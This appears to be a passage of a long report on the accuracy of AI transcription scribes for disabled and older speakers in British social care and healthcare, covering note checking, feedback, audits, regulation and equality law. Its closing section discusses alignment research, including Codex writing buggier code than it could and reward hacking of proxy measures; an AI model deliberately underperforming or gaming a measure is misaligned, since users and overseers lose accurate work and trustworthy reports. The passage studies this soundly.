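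All this assumes that the recording still exists. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that some transcription tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. An organisation that used such a tool and checked its notes once a year would have recordings for only about the last month. Lefley is mainly concerned about the family courts. If a parent denies making a statement that appears in a social worker's record, the court can't check without the recording. A parent could also falsely deny an accurate record, knowing that no recording can prove them wrong.

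Customers may have more control over how long recordings are kept than Lefley suggests. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland uses the Magic Notes tool with a 90-day limit, and Stephen Morgan, the council's service director for social work, says that councils can set the limit themselves. A small stratified sample, kept for longer with the speakers' agreement, would be enough for a spot check and would avoid the large store of very private conversations that keeping every recording would create.

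### How social workers check their notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute's report *Scribe and Prejudice* (February 2026) shows how much checking of AI notes varies in practice. The institute interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers and managers, between spring and autumn 2025. The interviewees came from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care legal advice organisation.

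Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers checked each note line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's records. Parker reports a wider range, from a few minutes to hours.

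The amount of checking probably depends partly on how far people trust the tool. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a passage of the report in which some social workers had seen potentially harmful misrepresentations and others were less aware of the risks. An average *r* can therefore be misleading. If half the staff notice 70% of serious errors and the other half notice 10%, the average is 40%. But if a client's only social worker is in the second group, that worker notices only 10% of the serious errors in the client's notes.

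The most serious error in the interviews was a note that wrongly recorded suicidal ideation. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker as saying that the client had "at no point" talked about it. The charity CARE (2026) writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but Bruff says the social worker removed this one before it reached the official record.

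Other errors did reach the files. One interviewee had seen wrong names in a child's file and an unrelated passage about someone's cat. Bruff also described notes that mentioned the weather or a family's pets when the important subject was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Several social workers disliked the formal style, and one called the way the tool referred to children in their care "horrific".

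Nobody in the interviews said that AI errors were getting through in their own notes, but this is very weak evidence that sign-off works, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' notes, which is better evidence that sign-off misses some errors, though 39 interviews can't show how many. The errors they described in colleagues' notes, such as a wrong name or an irrelevant mention of a cat, can be spotted by a reader who wasn't at the meeting. A plausible false statement about a client's medication would be much harder for a colleague to find.

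Pressure to save time could make the checking worse. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could use AI to move from one home visit a day to two, and Bruff heard of managers who set targets for the number of people seen each week. A social worker told the researchers that their team had talked more about time saved than about quality. In healthcare, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing notes, so some may skim them instead.

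None of these accounts links the errors to how a client spoke. Bruff raised speech impediments only as one of the open questions. The interviews therefore give good evidence about the third step, noticing errors, but very little about the fourth.

### The case for sign-off

Sign-off has a large advantage over any spot check because it covers every note. Suppose a service writes 10,000 notes a year, with the same assumptions as before. The failing group accounts for 200 of those notes, 60 of which contain a serious error. If the people signing off notice 40% of the errors, they correct 24. A random spot check of 50 notes, with the same 40% detection rate, would catch an average of 0.12 errors.

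The person signing off was also present. They saw the patient point to their left knee or shake their head, and they could ask again if the speech was unclear. A speech therapist who sees someone every week may understand them almost perfectly. No outside reviewer has all this information, and few have as strong a reason to get the note right as the social worker or clinician who is professionally responsible for it. For someone in that position, *r* could be far above 40%.

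Sign-off should also be compared fairly with people writing their own notes, because they forget things. Parker points out that a scribe's output may be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. In Joung, Nam and colleagues' *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, four South Korean social workers tried a scribe on home visits to older adults for two weeks, and said it found information they had missed during the interviews.

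That benefit also makes the notes harder to check. If a note contains something the social worker doesn't remember, it may be a detail they missed or something the software invented. A social worker who has learned that the scribe often records details they forget will be inclined to believe it. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* had a related worry, that the summaries might unduly influence their own reasoning. The problem grows with delay, because a social worker who waits until Friday to check a note has to recall that conversation among a week of others.

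Having heard the patient speak helps a doctor check the note least when the speech is hardest to understand. A doctor meeting someone with severe dysarthria for the first time also has to guess from context, and may guess the same common word as the software. If the patient says "choking" and the doctor hears "coughing", the doctor won't notice the error in a note that says "coughing". The case for sign-off is therefore very strong when the therapist signing the note knows the speaker, but weak when it is signed by an emergency department clinician who has never met them.

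Sign-off also does little to reveal a pattern. If 100 clinicians share the 10,000 notes equally, each sees about two notes a year from the failing group and corrects a serious error in one about once every four years, so the error looks like an isolated mistake. A specialist whose patients all have aphasia would notice the pattern quickly, but might have no way of knowing that the scribe works well for everyone else.

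Records of the corrections could bring this evidence together. In the 2024 pilot with 7,545 notes, the scribe's vendor reported what percentage of the text physicians had edited, and a vendor or hospital could compare that percentage between clinics. The measure would be crude, because people make many edits for style, and an unedited note may have had no errors or may not have been read. In the pilot that Medical Economics describes, physicians signed nearly 15% of notes without any edits. At Dumfries and Galloway, staff copy the finished note from Magic Notes into a separate records system, so the tool would not record any corrections they made after that.

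The council also has line managers check that records are personal to the child and don't read as if AI had written them. This should catch irrelevant details and poor language. But a manager who wasn't at the meeting has less information than the social worker who approved the note, so this second check is unlikely to catch many factual errors that the social worker missed.

Public support for scribes seems to depend heavily on human review. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports a survey experiment with carers in England. Each read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell on almost every measure when the description didn't mention a check. With a check,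 AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones on some measures, such as whether the person could provide enough information for a fair decision, and lower on others, such as privacy. The experiment measured people's opinion of human review, which might be lower if they knew that some checks take two minutes.

### User feedback

Organisations can also wait for users to report problems. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this worked in a large US hospital system, where physicians could type comments about a note into the scribe's app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. The comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

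The researchers used software to sort the comments by topic. After they removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, the largest topic was wrong medication names, doses and instructions, with 72 comments. Another 37 were about confusion over who had said what or who was in the room. The method can find real problems, including some that a word error rate would miss.

It also shows how strongly feedback depends on who sends it. Complaints about notes on sleep disorders made up 17% of the safety comments, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. Dai and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Another 415 physicians never commented, but they may have had plenty of problems and corrected the errors without reporting them.

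A failing group could easily go unnoticed in data like these. Suppose again that the group accounts for 2% of consultations and that 30% of its notes contain a serious error. Over 50,123 consultations, that is about 300 notes. If physicians noticed 40% of the errors and reported one in 20 of those, they would send six comments in 16 months. The smallest safety topic in the study had 28 comments. In the first round of sorting, the software set aside 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although they clearly included safety problems. Six comments from different physicians, some about a missing symptom and others about a wrong drug, would probably be set aside too.

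The sleep specialist suggests a way to make feedback more useful. One person who reports consistently from a specialist clinic can reveal a problem that hundreds of others would never mention. A hospital could ask a few speech therapists, stroke nurses and dementia specialists to comment on every note for a month, including the good ones. That would give it an error rate for those patients, whereas ordinary feedback gives only a list of complaints.

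Feedback forms could also ask whether the speaker was hard to understand. Without that question, someone has to notice that an error is connected to the person's speech and choose to write that down, and a physician correcting a note may see only a wrong dose.

### Complaints and people checking their own records

Patients know what they were trying to say, which gives their complaints one advantage over reports from staff. Patient complaints have already exposed some errors, including the Healthwatch cases of wrong drugs and diagnoses. But to complain, a patient has to get the record, read it, remember the conversation, recognise the error and explain it to staff, and a disability can interfere with any of these steps.

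People with dysarthria may be among the best reviewers of their own notes. On its own, dysarthria doesn't impair reading or memory, so if the doctor and the scribe both mistake "choking" for "coughing", the patient will know which word they said. Their main difficulty may be reporting the mistake if they have to do it by phone. An online form or an email address would be an easy way to avoid that.

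Aphasia often affects reading and writing as well as speech. Someone with mild aphasia may manage a short note. Six people from the Boston group compared versions of a transcript for Mei and colleagues, and they could judge which one best matched their meaning. Someone with severe aphasia may understand very little of a page of medical prose, or may see that a sentence is wrong but be unable to say why. Asking them to confirm each statement aloud can also fail, because some people with aphasia say "yes" when they mean "no".

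For people with dementia, memory is usually the bigger problem. They may read the note without difficulty but not remember the conversation well enough to dispute it. If they do object, staff may assume because of the diagnosis that they have forgotten what they said, and trust the fluent record instead. Staff may then dismiss a correct objection from the only person who noticed the error.

Checking the note before the patient leaves would avoid some of these difficulties. *For the record* cites a comparison in which scribes produced a first draft about a minute after a 15-minute consultation. The clinician could go through the draft's medicines, allergies and main symptoms in short sentences, with written words or pictures for the patient to point to. This takes time, and the patient may agree out of politeness, but the conversation is still fresh and the clinician can watch their reaction.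 It would also let someone who can't use an online record or complaints form correct a mistake before anyone acts on it.

People who find errors by themselves may be unusually well equipped to do so. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* describes a seriously ill physician assistant who found several inaccuracies in notes from different clinics. As a trained clinician, this patient knew what such a note should contain. A service that judged its scribe by complaints would hear more from patients like this than from people with severe aphasia or advanced dementia, even if their notes contained far more errors.

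Relatives and carers can help, especially if they were in the room and understand the person's speech. But they may not know what the person said at an appointment they didn't attend, and the person may not want them to read the record. Their presence can also introduce errors. Some of the comments Dai and colleagues analysed described notes that confused the patient's history with the caregiver's, so a daughter who speaks for her father has reason to check his record for her own illnesses.

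## What buyers, developers and regulators check at present

Buyers of AI scribes could test them on disabled and older people instead of waiting for complaints, but public documents suggest that few do. One of the fullest descriptions of a buyer's checks comes from Newcastle, where the council's adult social care staff use Magic Notes, the same tool as in Dumfries and Galloway.

### Magic Notes in Newcastle

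Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, published on 16 December 2025, is a transparency record, a standard form on which public bodies explain how they use algorithms. After a pilot, the council signed a 12-month contract for up to 6,000 hours of recorded conversation. Deepgram's software transcribes the speech, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback, and an OpenAI language model writes a summary. Staff must correct the transcript before they paste anything into the council's case records.

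The council recognises that errors could lead to unfair outcomes, "particularly for people with strong accents or atypical language". To guard against this, it relies on staff checks, tested templates and a figure of 98% transcription accuracy from Beam, the supplier. The council doesn't say whose speech Beam tested, how it counted errors, or whether the figure applies to Deepgram, Whisper or both.

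If 98% accuracy means a WER of 2%, an hour of conversation, at about 9,000 words, would contain about 180 errors. The average would be the same if a group that spoke 2% of the words had a WER of 50% and everyone else had 1%:

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2%

The 98% figure therefore doesn't address the risk the council has identified, which concerns particular speakers. It is almost certainly far too high for someone with severe dysarthria. In the TORGO test of September 2025, Deepgram's Nova-3 had a WER of 64% for such speakers, though the council doesn't name the Deepgram model it uses.

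A project team carries out audits, with monthly oversight and a more detailed review each quarter. The council doesn't say how many notes the team reads, whether anyone listens to the recordings, or whether the team compares groups of speakers. The team could do all of this. Beam keeps data for up to 120 days, so a quarterly reviewer might be able to hear conversations from the whole quarter.

The only impact assessment in the record is about data protection, which the council approved in October 2025 but has not published online. An equality assessment may exist elsewhere, and the formal evaluation planned for the end of the contract may include results by group. Newcastle's gaps are easier to see because it has told the public more than most councils have.

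### When a scribe counts as a medical device in Britain

No British rule requires the maker or buyer of an ordinary scribe to report its accuracy by speakers' disability or age. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, but under its guidance of 29 July 2026, most scribes that only write notes are not medical devices.

MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples to show which products count as medical devices. A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, nor is one that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the conversation. A product that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without a clinician's approval, is a device.

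The distinction depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, including what the manufacturer claims in advertisements. In one example, a scribe that works exactly like an exempt one is a device because its maker says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Two products could therefore make the same errors on the same patient's speech but face different rules. The guidance covers only which products are devices and how to classify them, so it sets no accuracy tests for any group of speakers.

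*AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes the guidance as a clarification of existing rules. But *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, an earlier article by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that previous MHRA guidance treated software as a device if it summarised consultations for the patient's electronic record, as most AI scribes do.

The requirements for NHS suppliers have loosened. In February, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) required registration in Class 1, the lowest-risk category of device, and evidence of post-market surveillance, in which the maker keeps checking for problems after the product goes on sale. NHS England's 29 July revision removed both from the list of things suppliers must demonstrate, although the notice's opening description still mentions Class 1.

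### What the NHS asks of suppliers and buyers

Suppliers applying to the registry must still submit a document on performance and monitoring. Under the February notice, this document should cover the model's accuracy and bias. Some suppliers may have included results for disabled speakers, but only NHS organisations can see the documents. NHS England checks them only for completeness and leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation that buys the product. Beam is one of the 30 suppliers on the registry.

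In the third version of its guidance for buyers, NHS England again warns that speech disorders can reduce accuracy. It tells them to confirm that a product works well for people with different accents, but only suggests a question they can ask about age and conditions such as aphasia. It sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require results for any group.

The guidance is stronger on monitoring after purchase. NHS England wants buyers to audit notes continually, and to collect and analyse their own data independently of the manufacturer. A hospital that audited a stratified sample could find a group of speakers whose speech the system transcribes poorly, but the guidance also allows random audits, which could miss such a group.

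NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to health service leaders, also says that contracts should give buyers the right to monitor performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. This is the most useful part of the current rules for disabled patients, because a buyer needs access to test an update. But the letter lists privacy, consent, information quality and automation bias as risks, and not unequal accuracy. Meanwhile, NHS England has directed health organisations to deploy the technology "at pace".

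Incident reports have so far provided little information. The *Health Service Journal* (HSJ, 2026) found that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices, received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to early May. HSJ also found only three of the 23 registered suppliers on the scheme's website, and the MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. By comparison, physicians in the single US hospital system that Dai and colleagues studied sent 390 safety-related comments in 16 months. The low British total is therefore much better evidence of under-reporting than of safety.

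The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, is studying scribes in hospitals and is due to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that work on adoption has focused more on efficiency than on safety. The government has not yet responded to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, published in September 2026.

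### The equality duty

Equality law may give disabled people more protection than device regulation does. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, including for disabled people and people of different ages. This duty applies to councils and NHS organisations whether or not their scribe is a medical device.

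The Act doesn't explicitly require accuracy figures by group. But in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached the duty by using facial recognition software without trying to establish, directly or through independent checks, that it had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court held that the force still had this duty even though the manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential. It also didn't accept that having a person check the software's matches was enough.

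A council that relies on a scribe supplier's overall accuracy figure and on staff sign-off has the same two safeguards that failed to satisfy the court in *Bridges*. A court might expect less investigation of a note-taking tool, because scribes don't pick people out for the police. No court seems to have decided such a case, so councils can't be sure how much testing the duty requires.

### The European Union and the United States

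Whether EU device law covers a product also depends on the product's intended purpose, and that law applies in Northern Ireland. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring results by group, because developers of high-risk systems must document accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used. However, a scribe that only drafts notes for a professional to check will often fall outside the high-risk category, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the high-risk rules.

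In the United States, developers often classify AI scribes as administrative tools, so the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate them, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires hospitals to communicate effectively with disabled patients, but it doesn't require them to measure a scribe's errors by group.

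Testing is therefore largely up to each health system. Duke University researchers cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Duke proposes evaluation framework for AI scribes as VC dollars pour in* say most systems rely on human reviewers, a method they call slow, expensive and subjective. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the 2024 pilot in which physicians rated 356 notes and looked for four types of error, including bias. A physician reviewing notes this way might notice a prejudiced phrase, but not a higher error rate for people with aphasia.

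### What developers publish

Developers of speech recognition publish many test results, but few for specific groups of speakers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten model families from companies and universities, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They counted 61 evaluations on English speech, but only 12 used recordings chosen partly for their range of accents. Four of the ten families had no such evaluation.

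Even a test on a varied collection of recordings reveals little about particular groups of speakers if the developer publishes only the overall result. Meta tested its MMS model on all of Common Voice, where minority accents make up a small part of the English recordings and English is only one of many languages.

Figures for older or disabled speakers are even rarer. Nvidia has published error rates by age for some of its Canary models, but its oldest group covers ages 46 to 85, combining people in mid-career with people at an age when dementia is common. Neither Amazon's 2022 study of voice clusters nor OpenAI's announcement of its December 2025 transcription model gave figures for disabled speakers.

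No supplier of medical scribe software seems to have published error rates for disabled or older patients. The best public figures for aphasia and dysarthria come from outside researchers, such as Mei and colleagues, and apply to the services as they were when tested. The largest developers that support the Speech Accessibility Project can't reasonably blame a lack of recordings, because they could test their current products on the project's recordings and publish the results.

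### A proposal for continuing audits

Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to Users when Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, propose audits that continue after a scribe is in use, similar to post-market surveillance of medical devices. They want auditors to:

- collect varied medical speech that represents real patients and clinicians
- use several measures of quality as well as WER
- study what patients and clinicians need from the product.

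Testers need several measures because word error rate (WER) misses some errors. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they audited wrote notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. The software had presented the patient's history as the clinician's own observations. A scribe could do this with a perfect transcript, so WER would not reveal it.

The same audit also shows that audit results are difficult to compare. Fox and colleagues argue that a failure rate depends on both the scribe and the reviewers' method, and that differences in method alone could explain why published rates vary so widely. If a hospital changes its reviewers or their instructions between two audits, it can't tell whether the scribe has improved. An auditor therefore needs a fixed written standard, and should have new reviewers rescore some old notes.

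The demand for representative speech needs some adjustment for disabled patients, because a stratified sample would serve them better than one that matched the patient population. The auditor can still weight the groups afterwards to get an overall figure.

Koenecke told Healthcare Brew (*OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, 2024) that audits take time and resources because researchers have to find recordings that are new to the model. By a rough estimate, a small audit still seems feasible. If 12 people with severe dysarthria, 12 with aphasia and 12 controls each record a ten-minute conversation, there are six hours of audio to transcribe. If careful transcription takes ten times as long as the recording, the reference transcripts take 60 hours. At 60 times, the low end of Harrington's estimate for indistinct police recordings, they take 360 hours,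 or about ten weeks for one person.

Recruiting the speakers and checking the notes would add to the cost, which a small GP practice would find hard to justify. But an independent body that held the recordings could spread the cost over all 30 registered products. It would need to replace some of the recordings from time to time.

Privacy is a harder problem because the most realistic recordings are of real consultations. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes that vendors report their systems' word error rate (WER) and label and time each person's speech, which would let auditors separate errors in transcribing the patient from those in transcribing the clinician. It also proposes that services routinely audit transcripts, which requires someone to keep a word-for-word record of what patients said. To test speech recognition, paid volunteers with speech disabilities could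 act out consultations about invented illnesses. This would provide realistic voices without any medical history leaving the clinic. Auditors would still need some real notes to find problems that nobody had thought to script.

An audit is useful only if someone acts on the results. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* recommends routine reporting by accent and speech impairment, and *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* says services also need clear criteria for switching a scribe off. In Newcastle, staff go back to pen and paper if the person objects to Magic Notes, but the council describes no similar rule for when the software can't recognise someone's speech. Such a rule should depend on how well the scribe works for the individual, since a ban based on diagnosis would also exclude people with mild dysarthria, whose speech the best systems recognise very well.

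### Why one test at purchase is not enough

A test at purchase covers only the models in the product on that day. According to Newcastle's record, outside companies manage the models in Magic Notes, but the record contains no mention of a test when a model changes.

Metzger and colleagues studied how such changes affect the recognition of accented speech by running 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had widened again by the latest release.

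They also averaged the rise in WER across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. On one set of short sentences, the average rise was 14.4 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.6 points for mainstream American speakers. The largest rise between consecutive systems was 65 points.

Most of the systems are not successive versions of one product. The 65-point rise, for example, is the difference between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, a model designed to cover more than 1,000 languages. A rise like that could happen if a scribe supplier replaced one company's model with another's, and is much larger than a buyer should expect from a routine update. Choosing the accent with the highest error rate in each set also makes large rises more likely. But mainstream American English ranked among the three most stable accents in all seven sets that included it, so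 the overall pattern doesn't depend only on that choice.

The study concerns accents. There is less evidence on how updates affect disabled speakers, but it suggests a similar conclusion. On the impaired speech in the first Speech Accessibility Project challenge, Whisper large-v3 made 28% more errors than the older large-v2, even though OpenAI had presented the new version as an improvement.

Retesting is easier than a first test because the recordings and reference transcripts already exist. Detecting a change also usually takes fewer speakers than comparing two groups, because each speaker's new result can be compared with their old one. A buyer's contract could require the supplier to announce model changes in advance and to run the old and new versions on the same disabled speakers before switching. Any supplier that still relies on OpenAI's original Whisper service will have to change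 models soon, because the service closes in February 2027.

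## In what sense this is an alignment failure

A supplier that retests its scribe and finds that it fails people with severe dysarthria still has to work out why. A better model may solve the problem if the current one just isn't good enough at recognising speech. But if developers and buyers have been pursuing the wrong goal, a better model may come closer to that goal and still fail these speakers.

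### Alignment, capability and fairness

AI alignment broadly means getting AI systems to do what people want, but researchers' definitions differ, and so do the verdicts they imply about speech recognition software. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gives one of the narrowest definitions, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant that misunderstands an instruction can still be aligned. By that standard, software that writes "coughing" for "choking" is aligned too, if it makes sense to speak of its motives at all. Christiano doubts that it means much to ask whether an assistant is aligned with a person it can't recognise or communicate with, and accepts that a broader definition would be defensible.

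Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI. They call it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, and a mistake when the AI doesn't know it is causing harm. Most speech recognition errors would be mistakes. But they use "know" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, so the boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

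Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three different ideas behind the word:

- **Task reliability:** the system does what people want it to do, and any shortfall from the most competent output is misalignment.
- **Social judiciousness:** the system, as people actually use it, doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- **Takeover avoidance:** a very capable system doesn't pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

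A bad transcript is a failure of task reliability, but so is every other imperfect output, so this criterion doesn't separate misalignment from lack of ability. Bad transcripts have nothing to do with AI takeover. They are a failure of social judiciousness if AI scribes make medical and social care worse for people who already find it hard to be understood.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, offers a more testable way to distinguish capability failures from misalignment. It counts a model as capable of a task even if the ability is latent, for example if fine-tuning on a relatively small amount of data brings it out. A bad output is a capability failure if the model lacks the ability. A model is misaligned if it gives a worse output than the user wants, although it can produce the better one and can tell which one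 the user wants. Codex was misaligned by this definition. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, it wrote buggier code than it was capable of, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for unfairness in which a model has high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority because it was trained for the average. Lin and colleagues call a system's lower accuracy for a social group a "service disparity" and class it as a harm in which a system distributes a resource unfairly.

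Unfairness concerns who gets the errors, while the other two definitions concern why the errors happen. A system that transcribes everyone equally badly has a capability failure but no service disparity. If it transcribes badly only for people with aphasia, it is unfair whether it lacks the ability to do better or fails to use it.

### The argument

The case for calling the scribe's failure one of alignment has four premises:

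1. The system's purpose is to record faithfully what each person said, because decisions about that person follow from the record.
2. Training and product selection reward average accuracy.
3. Average accuracy and faithful recording come apart for small groups who speak differently.
4. The people overseeing the system check it with the same average, so they miss the failure.

The system therefore pursues a measure that departs from its purpose, and nobody detects it.

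Transcribing speech "faithfully" could mean keeping every repetition or, as the Boston aphasia group preferred, keeping what the speaker meant to say. A transcript that records the wrong symptom or omits a "not" is unfaithful in both senses.

The conclusion fits a definition in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which borrows from economists' work on people who act on behalf of others. Under that definition, misalignment can exist without a bad motive. It arises when an AI has a badly specified objective, or when the AI and the people it acts for have unequal information. An average that leaves out a group is a badly specified objective, and a buyer who sees only the average lacks information.

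### Does the model have a wrong aim?

The purpose in the first premise is a human one. A sceptic can say that the model has no aim that could conflict with that purpose, and simply can't make out unclear speech.

An experiment at Google partly supports this. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, tested models on phrases read by people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, ALS and cerebral palsy. A small model had a word error rate of 38.2%. Google's much larger Universal Speech Model had a rate of 28.8%, although its training data did not represent such speech. Adding about 1,000 hours of disordered speech to the training data lowered the rate to 17.5%. Nearly half the total improvement came from using a generally better model, as one would expect if the problem was the model's lack of ability.

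But the other half came from data that made up only about 1% of the transcribed speech in training. Even less can be enough for a model that serves one person. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tobin and Tomanek, 2021) trained a separate model for each of 195 people with speech impairments. With three to four minutes of recordings, 63% of the speakers reached the study's target accuracy for controlling devices at home. With 18 to 20 minutes, 79% did. By the Codex test, a few minutes of speech are more likely to bring out an ability than create one, so the original model probably had much of what it needed for most of these speakers. The rest may have needed a more capable model, and home commands are much easier to recognize than a consultation.

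The Codex paper also makes an exception that weakens this reply. If a model fails on an unfamiliar input, it may not be capable of a good answer to that input, and the failure is one of robustness. Severely dysarthric speech is very unfamiliar to most models, so the sceptic is probably right that most of these errors don't show a misaligned model. The argument still holds as a claim about the people and procedures that decide what the model learns, which product is chosen and what counts as good enough.

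### Is the average a defensible goal?

Standard training looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and the loss ℓ is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct transcript *yᵢ* of the recording *xᵢ*. A group that supplies 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight, and a group that supplies none has no weight.

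A developer could defend prioritizing average accuracy because money and transcribers' time are limited, and an hour spent on common kinds of speech helps more people. The average also gives every example equal weight, which is one reasonable idea of fairness.

This defence works best when helping a small group makes the system worse for everyone else. In Google's experiment it didn't:

| Speech in the test | WER before | WER after adding disordered speech |
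|---|---|---|
| Mild impairment | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Moderate impairment | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| Severe impairment | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| General US English test | 13.5% | 13.5% |

*Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a recogniser built on a language model. Training on a mixture with 30% disordered speech significantly improved recognition of such speech, with little loss on typical speech.

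Tobin and colleagues call adding the data "an easy step". It was easier for Google than it would be for most companies, because Google already had nearly 957,000 suitable recordings from 1,246 people. A small scribe supplier would have to use the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings or buy a model from someone who had used them.

Average accuracy also lets slightly better notes for many patients offset a very bad note for one, who gains nothing from the others' improvement. Budget limits don't explain this trade-off, and while it may be acceptable for video captions, it is much harder to defend for a record that determines someone's medicine.

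### Speech that people can't understand either

One objection to the third premise is that the speech itself causes the gap. If human listeners can't make out the words, changing the target won't help.

Difficult speech must explain the errors for some speakers, but software can sometimes understand speech that strangers find hard. Tobin and colleagues cite work by Green and colleagues (2021) in which models trained on one person's speech outperformed human listeners on short phrases. The gains on impaired speech from fine-tuning also show that a good part of the gap is avoidable. And difficult speech can't explain why a change to a system's training improved average results but made them worse for non-native speakers in the Dutch experiment by Patel and colleagues.

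*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives a formal definition that helps to separate imperfect measures from dangerous ones. It calls a substitute measure "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true goal. Average accuracy fails this test if the true goal includes a faithful record for each person, but almost every other measure fails it too. The paper proves that when a system may choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, two measures can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

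*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this is too strict, and that a useful definition needs a reasonable substitute measure and a threshold below which the true result counts as a failure. Word error rate (WER) is a reasonable measure, so for scribes the threshold matters most. A buyer could set one by rejecting any product whose WER exceeds a stated limit for any tested group.

Optimising an incomplete measure more strongly can make results worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies the conditions under which optimising such a measure indefinitely drives overall benefit arbitrarily low. It also finds that letting people update the measure over time can lead to better results. For a scribe, that would mean adding a group's error rate to the target once somebody notices the problem, and noticing it depends on the checks in the fourth premise.

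### Does the fault lie with the deployers?

A developer might reply that it sold a general speech recogniser, and that the council or hospital chose to use it on people with aphasia and checked it badly. The fault would then lie in procurement.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper on algorithmic bias, distinguishes who is responsible for a bias from where the bias is located. A council can be responsible for using a speech recognition tool without testing it, but the higher error rate for aphasic speech is located in the model, so blaming the council doesn't reduce it.

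Buyers also cannot easily find what developers leave out. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) traces harm through data collection, annotation, training, evaluation and deployment. At the evaluation stage, benchmarks built around standard American English leave other speakers' problems out of the results. The review is about dialect, but a benchmark without dysarthric speech leaves out dysarthric speakers' problems in the same way.

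NHS England and Newcastle City Council have both acknowledged the risk, so the claim that nobody detects the failure is too strong. But overseers usually don't know how large the problem is in their product, or which people it affects.

### Three test cases

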